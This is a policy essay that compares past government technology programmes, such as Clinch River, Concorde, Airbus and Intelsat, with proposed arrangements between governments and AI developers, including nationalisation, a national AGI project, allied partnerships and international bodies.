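*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examined six American programmes: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. In an interview (Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*), Cohen said that communications satellites had clearly paid off and that solar cells were a technical success. She called the other four failures because the government did not change course when it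 learned that they probably would not work.

The Clinch River demonstration breeder in Tennessee fits the argument best. When planning began around 1970, officials expected electricity use to keep growing quickly and uranium to run short. By 1975, Cohen said, it was clear that these assumptions no longer held, yet the project, which had subcontractors all over the country, continued for eight more years. As its cost rose, the government cut the smaller research projects that might have led to a better breeder.

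Other motives helped to start the reactor programme. The Atomic Energy Commission needed a new mission because it had built more uranium enrichment plants than the country required, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. Nixon saw the reactor mainly as a way to win votes with government-funded jobs.

Electric utilities pledged about $257 million to the Clinch River breeder reactor, roughly 37% of the first full estimate of $699 million. Because the pledge was fixed, the government was responsible for the whole increase when the estimate reached about $4 billion in the early 1980s, and the utilities' share fell to around 6%. The utilities were the future customers, but none had ordered a commercial breeder. President Carter tried to end the project in 1977, mainly because breeders produce plutonium that could be used in weapons, but Congress kept funding it. The Senate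 refused more money in October 1983, by 56 votes to 40, after the government had spent about $1.7 billion.

Cohen's date of 1975 is perhaps a little early. Uranium prices rose steeply in the mid-1970s, and the 1973 oil embargo had made energy independence seem urgent, so continuing for a year or two was defensible. By the early 1980s uranium was cheap and utilities were cancelling ordinary reactors.

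| Programme | Public spending | Result | What the firms risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aircraft, 1946–1961 | About $1 billion | Engines tested on the ground | Almost nothing |
| American supersonic airliner, 1963–1971 | Nearly $1 billion | Two unfinished prototypes | 10% to 25% of the cost, refundable if the government cancelled |
| Concorde, 1962–2003 | Over £1 billion for development | 14 aircraft in airline service | Very little |
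| Clinch River, 1970–1983 | About $1.7 billion | Components, but no reactor | A fixed pledge of $257 million |

The supersonic airliner fits much of the argument, including the powerful senators and the growing emphasis on jobs, but Congress stopped it before either prototype was finished. An aide to one of the Washington senators explained that trading votes works only while an issue is too small for the public to notice. George Eads, a Princeton economist, helped make voters notice. When officials sent each member of Congress a map of the contracts their state would receive, he drew another showing that nearly every state would pay more in taxes than it gained.

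The other two cases, Concorde and the nuclear aircraft, need a different explanation. Britain stayed in Concorde mainly because its treaty with France bound it to, though protecting jobs in Bristol and Toulouse also mattered. The nuclear aircraft was a weapon, so its supporters could always argue that the Soviet Union might be building one. The project did rush past basic research, as Cohen and Noll predicted. Their theory explains well why weak projects survive, but less well why some end after two years of bad news and others after eight.

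### Reactors in France and Britain

Comparing countries that developed the same technology helps reduce bias in choosing cases. Nelson's *High-Technology Policies* compares five countries in civil aircraft, nuclear power and electronics. In nuclear power, France and Britain are useful to compare because both had a state-owned electricity company that was certain to buy the reactors.

France had developed its own gas-cooled reactor but gave it up in 1969 for the American pressurised-water design, which US utilities were already buying. After the oil crisis it ordered reactors in large batches. The state utility, Électricité de France, managed construction itself, and one manufacturer, Framatome, supplied 58 reactors in three main sizes. By 1990 they produced about three quarters of the country's electricity.

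Economists disagree about whether French reactors became much more expensive. Arnulf Grubler estimated in 2010 that the real cost per kilowatt had more than tripled between the first reactors and the last, but he had to infer each plant's cost from the utility's yearly spending. France's national auditors published the actual figures in 2012. In 2010 euros, the cost rose from about €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, finished in 1978, to about €2,060 at Chooz, finished in 2000. The last plant, Civaux, cost less than Chooz.

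Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used the auditors' figures and found that costs fell when the utility repeated a design and rose when it moved to a larger one. The auditors' evidence is better than Grubler's, so the true increase was probably closer to a doubling. American costs roughly tripled in eight years, even by the lower available estimate, so standardisation seems to have slowed the rise but not prevented it.

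Superphénix, a large French breeder reactor, was shut down for more than half of the time between its connection to the grid in 1986 and its closure in 1997. The same state, utility and industry had succeeded with ordinary reactors, which used a design that others had already tested. Superphénix was the first breeder of its size, and the case for building it depended on a uranium shortage that never came.

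Britain chose to develop its own reactor technology further. In 1965 its state utility compared bids for a new station at Dungeness, including American light-water designs, and chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor. The minister of power told Parliament that Britain had "hit the jackpot". The only reactor of this type then running produced about 30 megawatts, and each one at Dungeness was to produce 600. Three groups of companies then built different versions, so nobody gained much experience with any of them. The company that had won the Dungeness contract collapsed in 1969, the station did not produce electricity until 1983, and no other country bought the design.

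Some of the later stations using Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactor ran well for decades, so the design was not a technical failure. But in his 1977 lecture *Two British Errors*, the economist David Henderson judged that the reactor and Concorde had both wasted huge sums. He blamed a system in which outsiders could not see the evidence and officials rarely suffered for being wrong. Britain had held a competition between reactor designs, but it compared projections for an untested reactor with those for reactors that already had customers. The FAA made a similar mistake when it chose Boeing's swing-wing design for an American supersonic airliner.

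### Airbus

Airbus began with the same governments and some of the same companies as Concorde. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to develop the A300, a twin-engine wide-body airliner. The British government had just withdrawn, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed and invested its own money in the wings. American manufacturers dominated the market at the time. Even after the European consortia had begun to challenge them, the Americans made more than 80% of airliners outside the communist countries, according to *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft*.

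The main form of support was a loan that the company repaid through a charge on each aircraft it sold. If a government lends 1,000 and receives 2.5 per aircraft, it recovers its money, without interest, after 400 sales. If the company sells only 200, it repays 500 and the government loses the rest. If the charge continues after 400 sales, the government makes a profit. The loan protects the company from part of the loss when an aircraft sells poorly, but the company still earns more when it designs one that airlines want.

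A strict rule for cancelling programmes with few orders might have ended Airbus. In 1976 the A300 looked rather like Concorde, with almost no new orders and mostly European national airlines as customers. The next year the American airline Eastern borrowed four for a trial at very little cost. It found them cheap to run, which Concorde was not, and ordered 23 in 1978. The A300 had sold poorly because airlines doubted a new supplier, while Concorde had sold poorly because it was uneconomic. Officials had to look at operating costs to tell the difference.

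Airbus has delivered more airliners than Boeing in most years since 2003. It is harder to judge whether Europeans gained more than they spent. Airlines and passengers everywhere benefited from the competition, while Airbus took some of its sales from American firms. European governments lent to Airbus on cheaper terms than private investors would have offered, and they did not recover all the money. When Airbus announced in 2019 that it would stop making the A380, its largest airliner, it had not fully repaid the German loan.

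The United States objected for decades to European governments' loans to Airbus. A 1992 agreement limited the loans to a third of a new aircraft's development cost, but the United States withdrew from it in 2004 and took the dispute to the World Trade Organization. Europe complained in return about American support for Boeing. The organisation ruled against both sides, allowing American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year and European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods. In 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years.

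### Buyers, rivals and the power to stop

State-led programmes gained much less from a guaranteed buyer than from one that could refuse. Britain's utility bought gas-cooled reactors, and British Airways and Air France flew Concorde, but all three belonged to the state sponsoring the product, so their orders were weak evidence of demand. Eastern Air Lines' order for the Airbus A300 was much stronger evidence, because Eastern could have bought from Boeing. France's nuclear programme is a partial exception. The French utility had no real choice about going nuclear, but it did choose a reactor that private utilities elsewhere had already bought.

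Competition between designs was useful when somebody tested the hardware and then chose. The Army built plants for several uranium and plutonium processes at once and kept what worked. The nuclear aircraft programme also had two competing engines, but after ten years the Pentagon still planned to wait until 1962 to choose between them. Officials chose the designs for the supersonic airliner and the British reactor too early.

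Writing down reasons to stop a programme is not enough. Nixon ignored Kennedy's three conditions for stopping, and it was Congress that finally acted on them. NASA's milestone payments to Rocketplane Kistler worked better because they stopped automatically when the company missed its target. NASA could also do without that company, whereas Britain risked a lawsuit if it left Concorde.

Private money improved decisions only when the firm could lose it. Boeing accepted a small, refundable share of the cost of the first supersonic airliner and refused to invest in the second. The Clinch River utilities had a real stake, but it was fixed, so they had no financial reason to object as costs rose. Risking its own money did not guarantee a firm's success. General Electric and Westinghouse lost heavily on their fixed-price reactors, and de Havilland's Comet failed although the company had customers.

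These comparisons rest on fewer than a dozen programmes, which also differed in engineering difficulty. Governments tend to take on projects that investors have turned down, so a high failure rate would not by itself prove that governments manage projects badly. *Across the "Second Valley of Death"* (Hart, 2017) calls the federal record on demonstration projects "not encouraging" but argues that new energy technologies still need such projects and that private investors will not pay their full cost.

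## How far do these cases carry over to AI?

The history carries over to AI only partly. The US government paid for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, but private companies now pay for most leading AI work, employ the leading experts and sell mainly to civilian customers. AI is most like nuclear technology in its physical inputs. The largest models need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, and a state can monitor these more easily than ideas.

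| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Airliners after 1945 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading experts | Universities and firms working for the Army | NASA and its contractors | Manufacturers | Private companies |
| Main source of money | State | State | Firms, helped by military work | Firms and their investors |
| Goal | One weapon | One landing | A product for airlines | A general capability |
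| Copying the result | Hard without factories | Hard without factories | Hard without factories | Easy for anyone who obtains the finished model |
| Scarce input a state can control | Uranium-235 and plutonium | None comparable | None comparable | Advanced chips, in part |
| Main customers | State | State | Airlines | Businesses and consumers |

### Expertise and goals

The Manhattan Project had an unusual concentration of experts, whereas AI researchers work for competing companies. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that many of the physicists behind the new science left Central Europe for the United States in the 1930s, and that the war then brought nearly all the relevant talent together on one task.

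A government would also have less bargaining power with AI companies than General Groves had with DuPont, which knew how to build factories but had no nuclear experience. The leading AI companies already know how to make what a government would want. Officials would be in a position closer to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which depended on Boeing to explain how the 737 MAX's software worked.

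The bomb was also a clearer goal than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. The bomb's builders had to separate uranium, make plutonium and get it to explode, and the test of July 1945 clearly showed that they had succeeded. Martin and Halina, writing in about 2019, saw no such list of problems for AGI and no agreed test for it.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) suggests that a crash programme helps only once researchers can divide the problem into parts that many people can work on at the same time. The paper argues that if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear weapons research in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what the parts were. The Pentagon's research agency made the mistake of starting too early with AI. From 1983 to 1993, it spent about $100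 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, with only a primitive idea of what general intelligence would require.

In 2020 Levin and Maas took private investors' caution as a sign that AI had not reached the stage at which money can buy progress. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded it. By the same test, the spending of 2026 implies that many investors now think AI has reached that stage. They may be wrong, as utilities were about the cost of reactors in the 1960s. But building bigger computers and training bigger models on them is an engineering task that a company can plan and pay for, which partly answers Martin and Halina.

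Even so, AI has several goals and depends on private buyers, which makes it resemble federal energy research more than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares the three. The bomb and the Moon landing each had one goal and one customer, the government. Energy research after the oil embargo of 1973 had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and private buyers had to want the results. It cost more in total, $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, compared with $22 billion for the bomb and $98 billion for Apollo, but most observers consider it less successful.

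In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer Apollo as a model because it was public and civilian. They also expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology whose value depends on how widely people use it. Their argument against a secret military project is stronger than their argument for Apollo. Apollo also had one goal and one customer, and it brought no measurable gain in local productivity. NACA's shared wind tunnels and the government's early chip purchases did more to spread a technology across an industry.

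### Copies, chips and customers

A country that knows how a bomb works must still build the factories to make one, as Britain found after the war. A finished AI model, by contrast, is a computer file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. A thief who copies the file gets the model's abilities without repeating the work of training it, though running the model still takes powerful computers. The skill needed to train the next model is probably harder to steal.

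*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The US government restricted exports of encryption for national security reasons, but it could not stop the algorithms and software from being copied and spread, and the controls were legally doubtful under free-speech law. Vermeer therefore advises caution about any policy that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights.

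Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have concentrated on things governments can monitor, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. The nearest equivalent for AI is the specialised chip. A very large national AI project would be hard to hide because of the chips and power it would need. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training one model in such a project would take the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, which is more power than New York City uses on average.

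But chips are harder to control than bomb material. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, whereas ordinary businesses rent the same chips that train the largest models. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with fewer or older chips, and Chessen and Martell list this among China's ways around American export controls. Vermeer warns that controlling hardware may stop working if people can eventually make dangerous models on general-purpose computers.

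Ownership also differs. After 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission decided who could use fissile material because the state already owned it. Private companies own most of the chips in American data centres, so a government that wanted similar control over chips would have to restrict how those companies use their property, or take it.

AI companies have more freedom to refuse the state's terms because they have civilian customers. Amazon expects to spend most of its 2026 investment on AWS, which rents computing power to other businesses. AI companies are in much the same position as the firms that refused the government's first patent clause in 1940.

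### Comparing the money

According to Berg and Ho, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy. They put NASA's peak spending during Apollo at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Chessen and Martell, Levin and Maas, and the Congressional Research Service all put Apollo at 0.4%.

The two figures for the space programme differ mainly because the lower one covers only Apollo, while the higher one covers all of NASA. Apollo received $3.0 billion in 1966, which was 2.2% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. NASA as a whole, which also paid for other spacecraft and its own research, received about 4.4% of the federal budget that year. That is twice Apollo's share, which corresponds to 0.8% of GDP. However, the Congressional Research Service gives NASA's total for 1966 as $4.5 billion, which would be only about 0.6% of GDP.

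Private spending on computing is now well above either figure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports these capital spending plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together they come to as much as $740 billion. Berg and Ho's figures imply a GDP of about $30.5 trillion, so the four companies' share would be

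740 / 30,500 ≈ 2.4%.

| | Share of US GDP | Equivalent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo alone, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| All of NASA, peak year | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Four companies' plans for 2026 | up to 2.4% | up to $740 billion |

Some of the $740 billion is not for AI, and some is for sites outside the United States. AWS, which also sells computing services unrelated to AI, accounted for $51.1 billion (65%) of Amazon's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to company results compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Still, if only a third of the four companies' total went to AI in the United States, it would match NASA's peak, and a sixth would match the Manhattan Project's.

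Dreier puts the cost of the whole Moon programme, including the earlier Gemini flights, at $28.0 billion, equivalent as a share of the economy to $717 billion in 2020. Adjusted for economic growth since then, the companies' planned spending for this one year equals roughly 70% of that total. It also exceeds federal spending on research and development. Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* reports that this spending peaked at 1.86% of GDP in 1964 and has since fallen to 0.61%.

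However, these sums pay for different things. The Manhattan Project's money went to one organisation with one purpose, whereas the four companies compete with one another and spend much of their money on machines that will serve paying customers rather than train new models. The totals also leave out most of what the companies pay their researchers.

Martin and Halina thought that only a wealthy state, probably at war, could spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Levin and Maas likewise thought that private companies could not afford a crash programme for AGI. Those judgements were reasonable at the time, but private spending in 2026 has made them outdated.

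Private funding can also fall sharply. Adding SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, brings planned spending for 2026 to $828 billion. All five companies except Microsoft spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Worry about the spending helped to reduce the value of the Nasdaq 100 companies by more than $1 trillion on 30 October. If investors pulled back sharply, the government might face a situation like that of 1948, when Congress increased military orders partly to keep aircraft manufacturers in business.

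### Could a national project still speed things up?

Berg and Ho imagined a project that the US government starts, that pools private computing, and that spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. They calculated how much computing three years at NASA's level would buy for a single training run of 100 days:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

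In this formula, 80% of the yearly $244 billion goes to hardware. A dollar initially buys 22 billion operations per second, and that amount grows by 30% a year. The formula uses a period of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips do useful work 40% of the time, and a less precise form of arithmetic doubles their speed.

A second method, which extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumed that most of the chips would be pooled, gave about 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

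That estimate no longer holds in its original form. A project that began now would have about one year of spending before the end of 2027, not three. Public money would also add less to what companies already spend. An extra $244 billion on top of $740 billion is an increase of about a third. If the computing used for the largest models grows fourfold a year, the trend that Berg and Ho started from, and if computing rises in line with spending, the gain in time is

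ln(1.33) / ln(4) ≈ 0.2 years,

or about two and a half months. It would be smaller still if chip factories could not fill the extra orders.

Pooling the companies' computers would matter more. Berg and Ho estimated that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing, equal to about a year of growth if computing quadruples annually. The government would need to spend little, but it would need a great deal of authority over private firms, of the kind the AAA rating gave the Manhattan District.

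Pooling has drawbacks that the estimate leaves out. Customers would lose the use of the machines, and one project would replace several competing ones, whereas the Army tried several methods of making bomb material at once. Berg and Ho also warn that very large training runs need smaller experiments first, which take time however large the budget. A war over Taiwan, one of the events that might lead to such a project, could cut off its supply of chips.

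### How often has the US government been in control?

Another way to use history is to count cases. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important innovations from 1880 to 2023, and a later analysis used it to estimate how often the US government had been in control. It defined control as the ability to take at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying a technology. By that test the government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 innovations, or 28%. (The fractions come from innovations with several developers.)

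The share was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% at other times. It was 38% for projects that would cost more than $1 billion at the same share of today's economy and 24% for cheaper ones, but the 38% figure is based on three cases out of eight.

The coding is open to serious objections. The list treats the aeroplane as free of government control because the Wright brothers worked privately, although manufacturers later built aircraft largely for the armed services. One critic also objected that it treats the decoding of the human genome as free of government control, although the US government started, largely paid for and directed the project. Counting just these two as controlled would raise the estimate from 28% to 35%. The list also mixes whole fields, such as nanotechnology, with single laboratory results.

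The analyst replied that the labels were reasonable on average and that nobody knows which stage of AI development will prove decisive. This is a defence of the method but also a weakness, because a single label cannot describe how the roles of government and private developers differed between stages. In aviation, private inventors built the first aeroplane, the military paid for the first American jet engine, and private firms chose which airliners to make.

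*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports forecasts from a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The organisers asked them to assume that, by 2035, an American developer would become the first to build an AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. The participants then estimated the chance that the government would both decide when to start and stop the system's development and acquire the resulting system.

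On average, participants put the chance of a government project at 34%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. Forecasters averaged 28% and policy experts 40%. Participants thought the most likely form was a government-led group of laboratories, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor, at 9%. They gave only 4% to nationalising a company partway through the work. Those who expected a government project stressed competition with China, while those who doubted it thought officials would prefer private development or act too late.

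The organisers also showed the participants 35 past American innovations in five groups. The share that the government had led depended heavily on the group:

| Group of past innovations | Led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Very expensive projects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% |
| Technologies with civilian and military uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Earlier AI systems | 23% |

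AI belongs in all five groups, so the historical rate could be anywhere from 23% to 78%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing these data, and the group they cited most often as a reason was the very expensive projects. Governments are expected to lead such projects because no private company can afford them, but the spending plans of 2026 have weakened that argument. The earlier AI systems are closer in kind, but most cost far less. The participants' forecasts changed little, and their first guesses predicted their final answers very well. The workshop is therefore better evidence of how much informed people disagree than of what will happen.

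### Is the nuclear comparison useful?

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons have become common in Washington, where the energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but finds one helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people, so in both cases one person has enormous responsibility.

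Gibbons notes that a nuclear weapon kills directly, while a released AI model does damage when other people misuse it, so its developer cannot foresee all the ways people will use it. The source of authority also differs, because voters elect the president but not the head of a company.

According to Vermeer, whether the nuclear model fits AI depends on how AI develops. It fits if AI poses serious risks, costs a great deal to build and needs equipment that governments can monitor. If the risks prove small, the internet is a better guide, since private groups set most of its standards by agreement. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to make, genetic engineering is a closer comparison. Scientists in that field agreed in the 1970s to halt certain experiments until they understood the risks, but a similar call for a pause in AI in 2023 had little effect. Different models may apply to different AI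 systems at the same time, with the nuclear model fitting only the largest.

The history of the bomb also shows that the people who build a technology can have little say in how it is used. Martin and Halina accept this part of the analogy, though they reject most of it. The Franck Report of 1945, written by a group of the project's scientists in Chicago, urged the government not to use the bomb in war and predicted an arms race, but it had little influence on the decision. AI developers have more control over their work for now, because their companies own it, but they could lose that control if a government took over.

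Levin and Maas give a reason to take the nuclear case seriously even if AI is a poor match for it today. Governments find it easy to cooperate while AGI seems distant. If they came to believe that a large enough effort could produce it within a few years, each would have a strong incentive to move first, and existing agreements might collapse quickly.

Most technologies that matter to armies never led to a state takeover. Every tank and bomber depends on electricity and steel, but governments mostly buy these from private firms and keep only the last steps of making a weapon secret. AI will follow that pattern if turning a general model into a weapon takes a lot of further work with secret data and equipment. But if a model is dangerous as soon as its training ends, a rival that steals the weights gets nearly everything it needs to build a weapon, and governments will have a much stronger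 reason to control the companies that train such models.

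## What arrangements between governments and AI developers have been proposed or tried?

Proposals for dividing control of AI between states and companies range from seizing the companies to selling their shares to investors worldwide. The US government has so far left the companies privately owned and has acted mainly as a customer, a provider of research facilities and a controller of exports. The table starts with the proposal that would give one government the most control.

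| Arrangement | Who decides | Who owns | Who pays | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The state | The state | The former owners, if the state pays no compensation | None close |
| Centralised national project | Federal officials, perhaps with an expert board | The state, or companies under contract | The state | Manhattan Project |
| Partnership with allies | The US government, after consulting allies and companies | States and companies together | States, companies and investors | F-35 fighter |
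| International body | Member states, by weighted vote | Member states and investors | Member states and investors | Intelsat |
| Soft nationalisation | Companies, within limits that the state tightens | Private investors | Private investors and government customers | Defence contractors |
| Open global investment | Company boards, under the host country's laws | Investors worldwide | Investors worldwide | Multinational companies |

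### Taking over the companies

The journalist Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the US government should take over the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He says a few executives whom the public cannot trust control something like a weapon of mass destruction. His evidence includes a draft bill backed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, but a threshold for blocking a release would not excuse smaller harms under other laws.

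His chosen tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which probably cannot do what he wants. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the Act mainly makes companies fill government orders before any others. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Paying the market price would cost trillions of dollars. Confiscation could damage the whole stock market, since technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500's value.

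Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes every form of state ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company. Thierer objects mainly that officials would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions to develop. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

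Britain's choice of reactor in 1965 and the American choice of supersonic airliner in 1966 support his fear, because officials picked designs before anyone had tested them at full size. The argument is weaker against a non-voting shareholding, because a government could collect half of a company's dividends and still leave the technical choices to its managers.

### One national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether it is wise.

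The US government might not have to buy any company to set up a government-led AI programme. Under a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, it could compel companies to accept contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If it took enough of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a very large model. Lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

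Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards:

- Technical staff report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model shows a dangerous ability from an agreed list.
- Both staff and leaders can call an emergency pause, and each new stage needs a positive case that it is safe.
- A board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, approves or rejects the training of new models.
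- Internal auditors check how managers handle risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division tracks rival countries and plans for events such as the theft of a model.
- Engineers develop ways to verify a future international agreement to limit AI.
- The board limits how far AI systems may carry out AI research themselves.

For urgent reports, she suggests copying CRITIC, a government message system. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

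Routine reports are harder to time. In 2025 the developers' own rules called for new tests after a twofold increase in "effective compute" at OpenAI, a fourfold increase at Anthropic and a sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing. If it grew fourfold a year, OpenAI would test every 6 months, Anthropic every 12 and Google DeepMind nearly every 16. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adding quarterly reports, which would shorten the gaps.

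The board is probably the most important of the seven. Unless someone outside the chain of command has the legal power to enforce it, a rule for pausing an AI project could fail, as President Kennedy's conditions for stopping the supersonic airliner did.

The strongest objection is that one government, or a few people within it, would control an extremely powerful technology. Belfield adds that other countries might fear an attack and respond by racing or threatening force. Safeguards inside the project would do little to reassure a rival that could not see them working.

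### A partnership with allies

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, prefers a partnership in which the US government would make the decisions, and its allies and the leading companies would contribute money, chips, energy and staff. Allies and companies could leave if they disliked the result.

Belfield's main precedent is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors in several countries. Allied governments joined at one of three levels, according to how much they paid. Their level affected how much technology they received, which subcontracts their firms could bid for and how early they got the aircraft. He concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

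The partnership would begin with a pilot in which members promised to buy the next generation of AI chips before production, then used them to train one leading model. If the pilot worked, they would build a bigger computer every year or two. Eventually chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the partnership for a set period, so private developers would have to join it or train smaller models. The government could therefore end private competition at the frontier without banning it.

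Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. He ranks the partnership first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The security problem is partly cultural, because protecting against foreign spies might require background checks, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones, which would slow research and drive some staff away.

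The case for sharing costs has weakened since 2024. Belfield thought a computer costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company" even for the largest firms, but four companies together planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. The United States still needs its allies to make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. These countries might want more than consultation in return, but giving every member a vote could lead to deadlock.

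### Comsat, Intelsat and an international project

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, offers a way to give allies votes without deadlock. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes Intelsat's history.

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told regulators that it wanted to build a global satellite system. American officials feared a monopoly that would mostly serve rich countries, where the telephone traffic was. They wanted to reach developing countries too, and to win support there against the Soviet Union. The Defense Department favoured a private owner because it expected legislation to take longer, while the State and Justice Departments favoured public ownership.

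Congress chose a mixture of private ownership and some government control. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created Comsat, a private company with a legal duty to build a global satellite system with other countries. Communications companies and the general public each held half of its shares. Each group was represented by six of the 15 directors, and the President appointed the other three. The first sale of shares raised $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money.

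In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries formed Intelsat to own communications satellites. Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Each country's share of the vote depended on its expected use of the system. The United States had 60.1% at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5%.

The United States still could not settle everything alone, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

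Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The United States had quickly obtained favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the US vote at 40% and ended Comsat's management of Intelsat after a transition. Other satellite systems and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. The United States also had less reason to support Intelsat after the Cold War, and it became a private company in 2001.

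Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a draft treaty based on this history. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Members would ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

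The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that stopped training such models themselves, and the project would sell the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

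The second condition may matter more than the first. The plan gives the United States 52% of the votes, but only countries could vote. If companies bought all of the 23% on sale, and the treaty did not fix the American share of the vote, it would rise to

52 / (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5%,

just over two thirds. The need for six of the nine founders to agree would then be the only real check.

The plan also includes a physical check, which Intelsat lacked. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, every founder could switch them off, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. The Pentagon seems unlikely to depend on a system that New Zealand could turn off.

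The largest difference from the 1960s is who controls the technology. The US government then had a monopoly on American rockets, so even AT&T could not have launched a satellite without it, but private companies now own nearly all the advanced AI chips. Armed forces could also build their own satellite networks and leave Intelsat for commercial use, whereas a bank and an army may use the same AI model. Forethought considers its draft a work in progress, and worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power in a single project.

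### Control without ownership

Soft nationalisation usually means that the state gains more control over companies without owning them, although Thierer also applies the term to government shareholdings and profit-sharing. The companies keep their managers and investors, but the state inspects them, sets security rules, limits who they can sell to and has a say in what they release.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) lists tools that the US government already uses to influence defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin. The government is their main customer, decides which of their employees may see classified information, places its own staff in their factories and restricts what they tell foreigners. It can also require contractors to fill its orders first, and it can block foreign investors.

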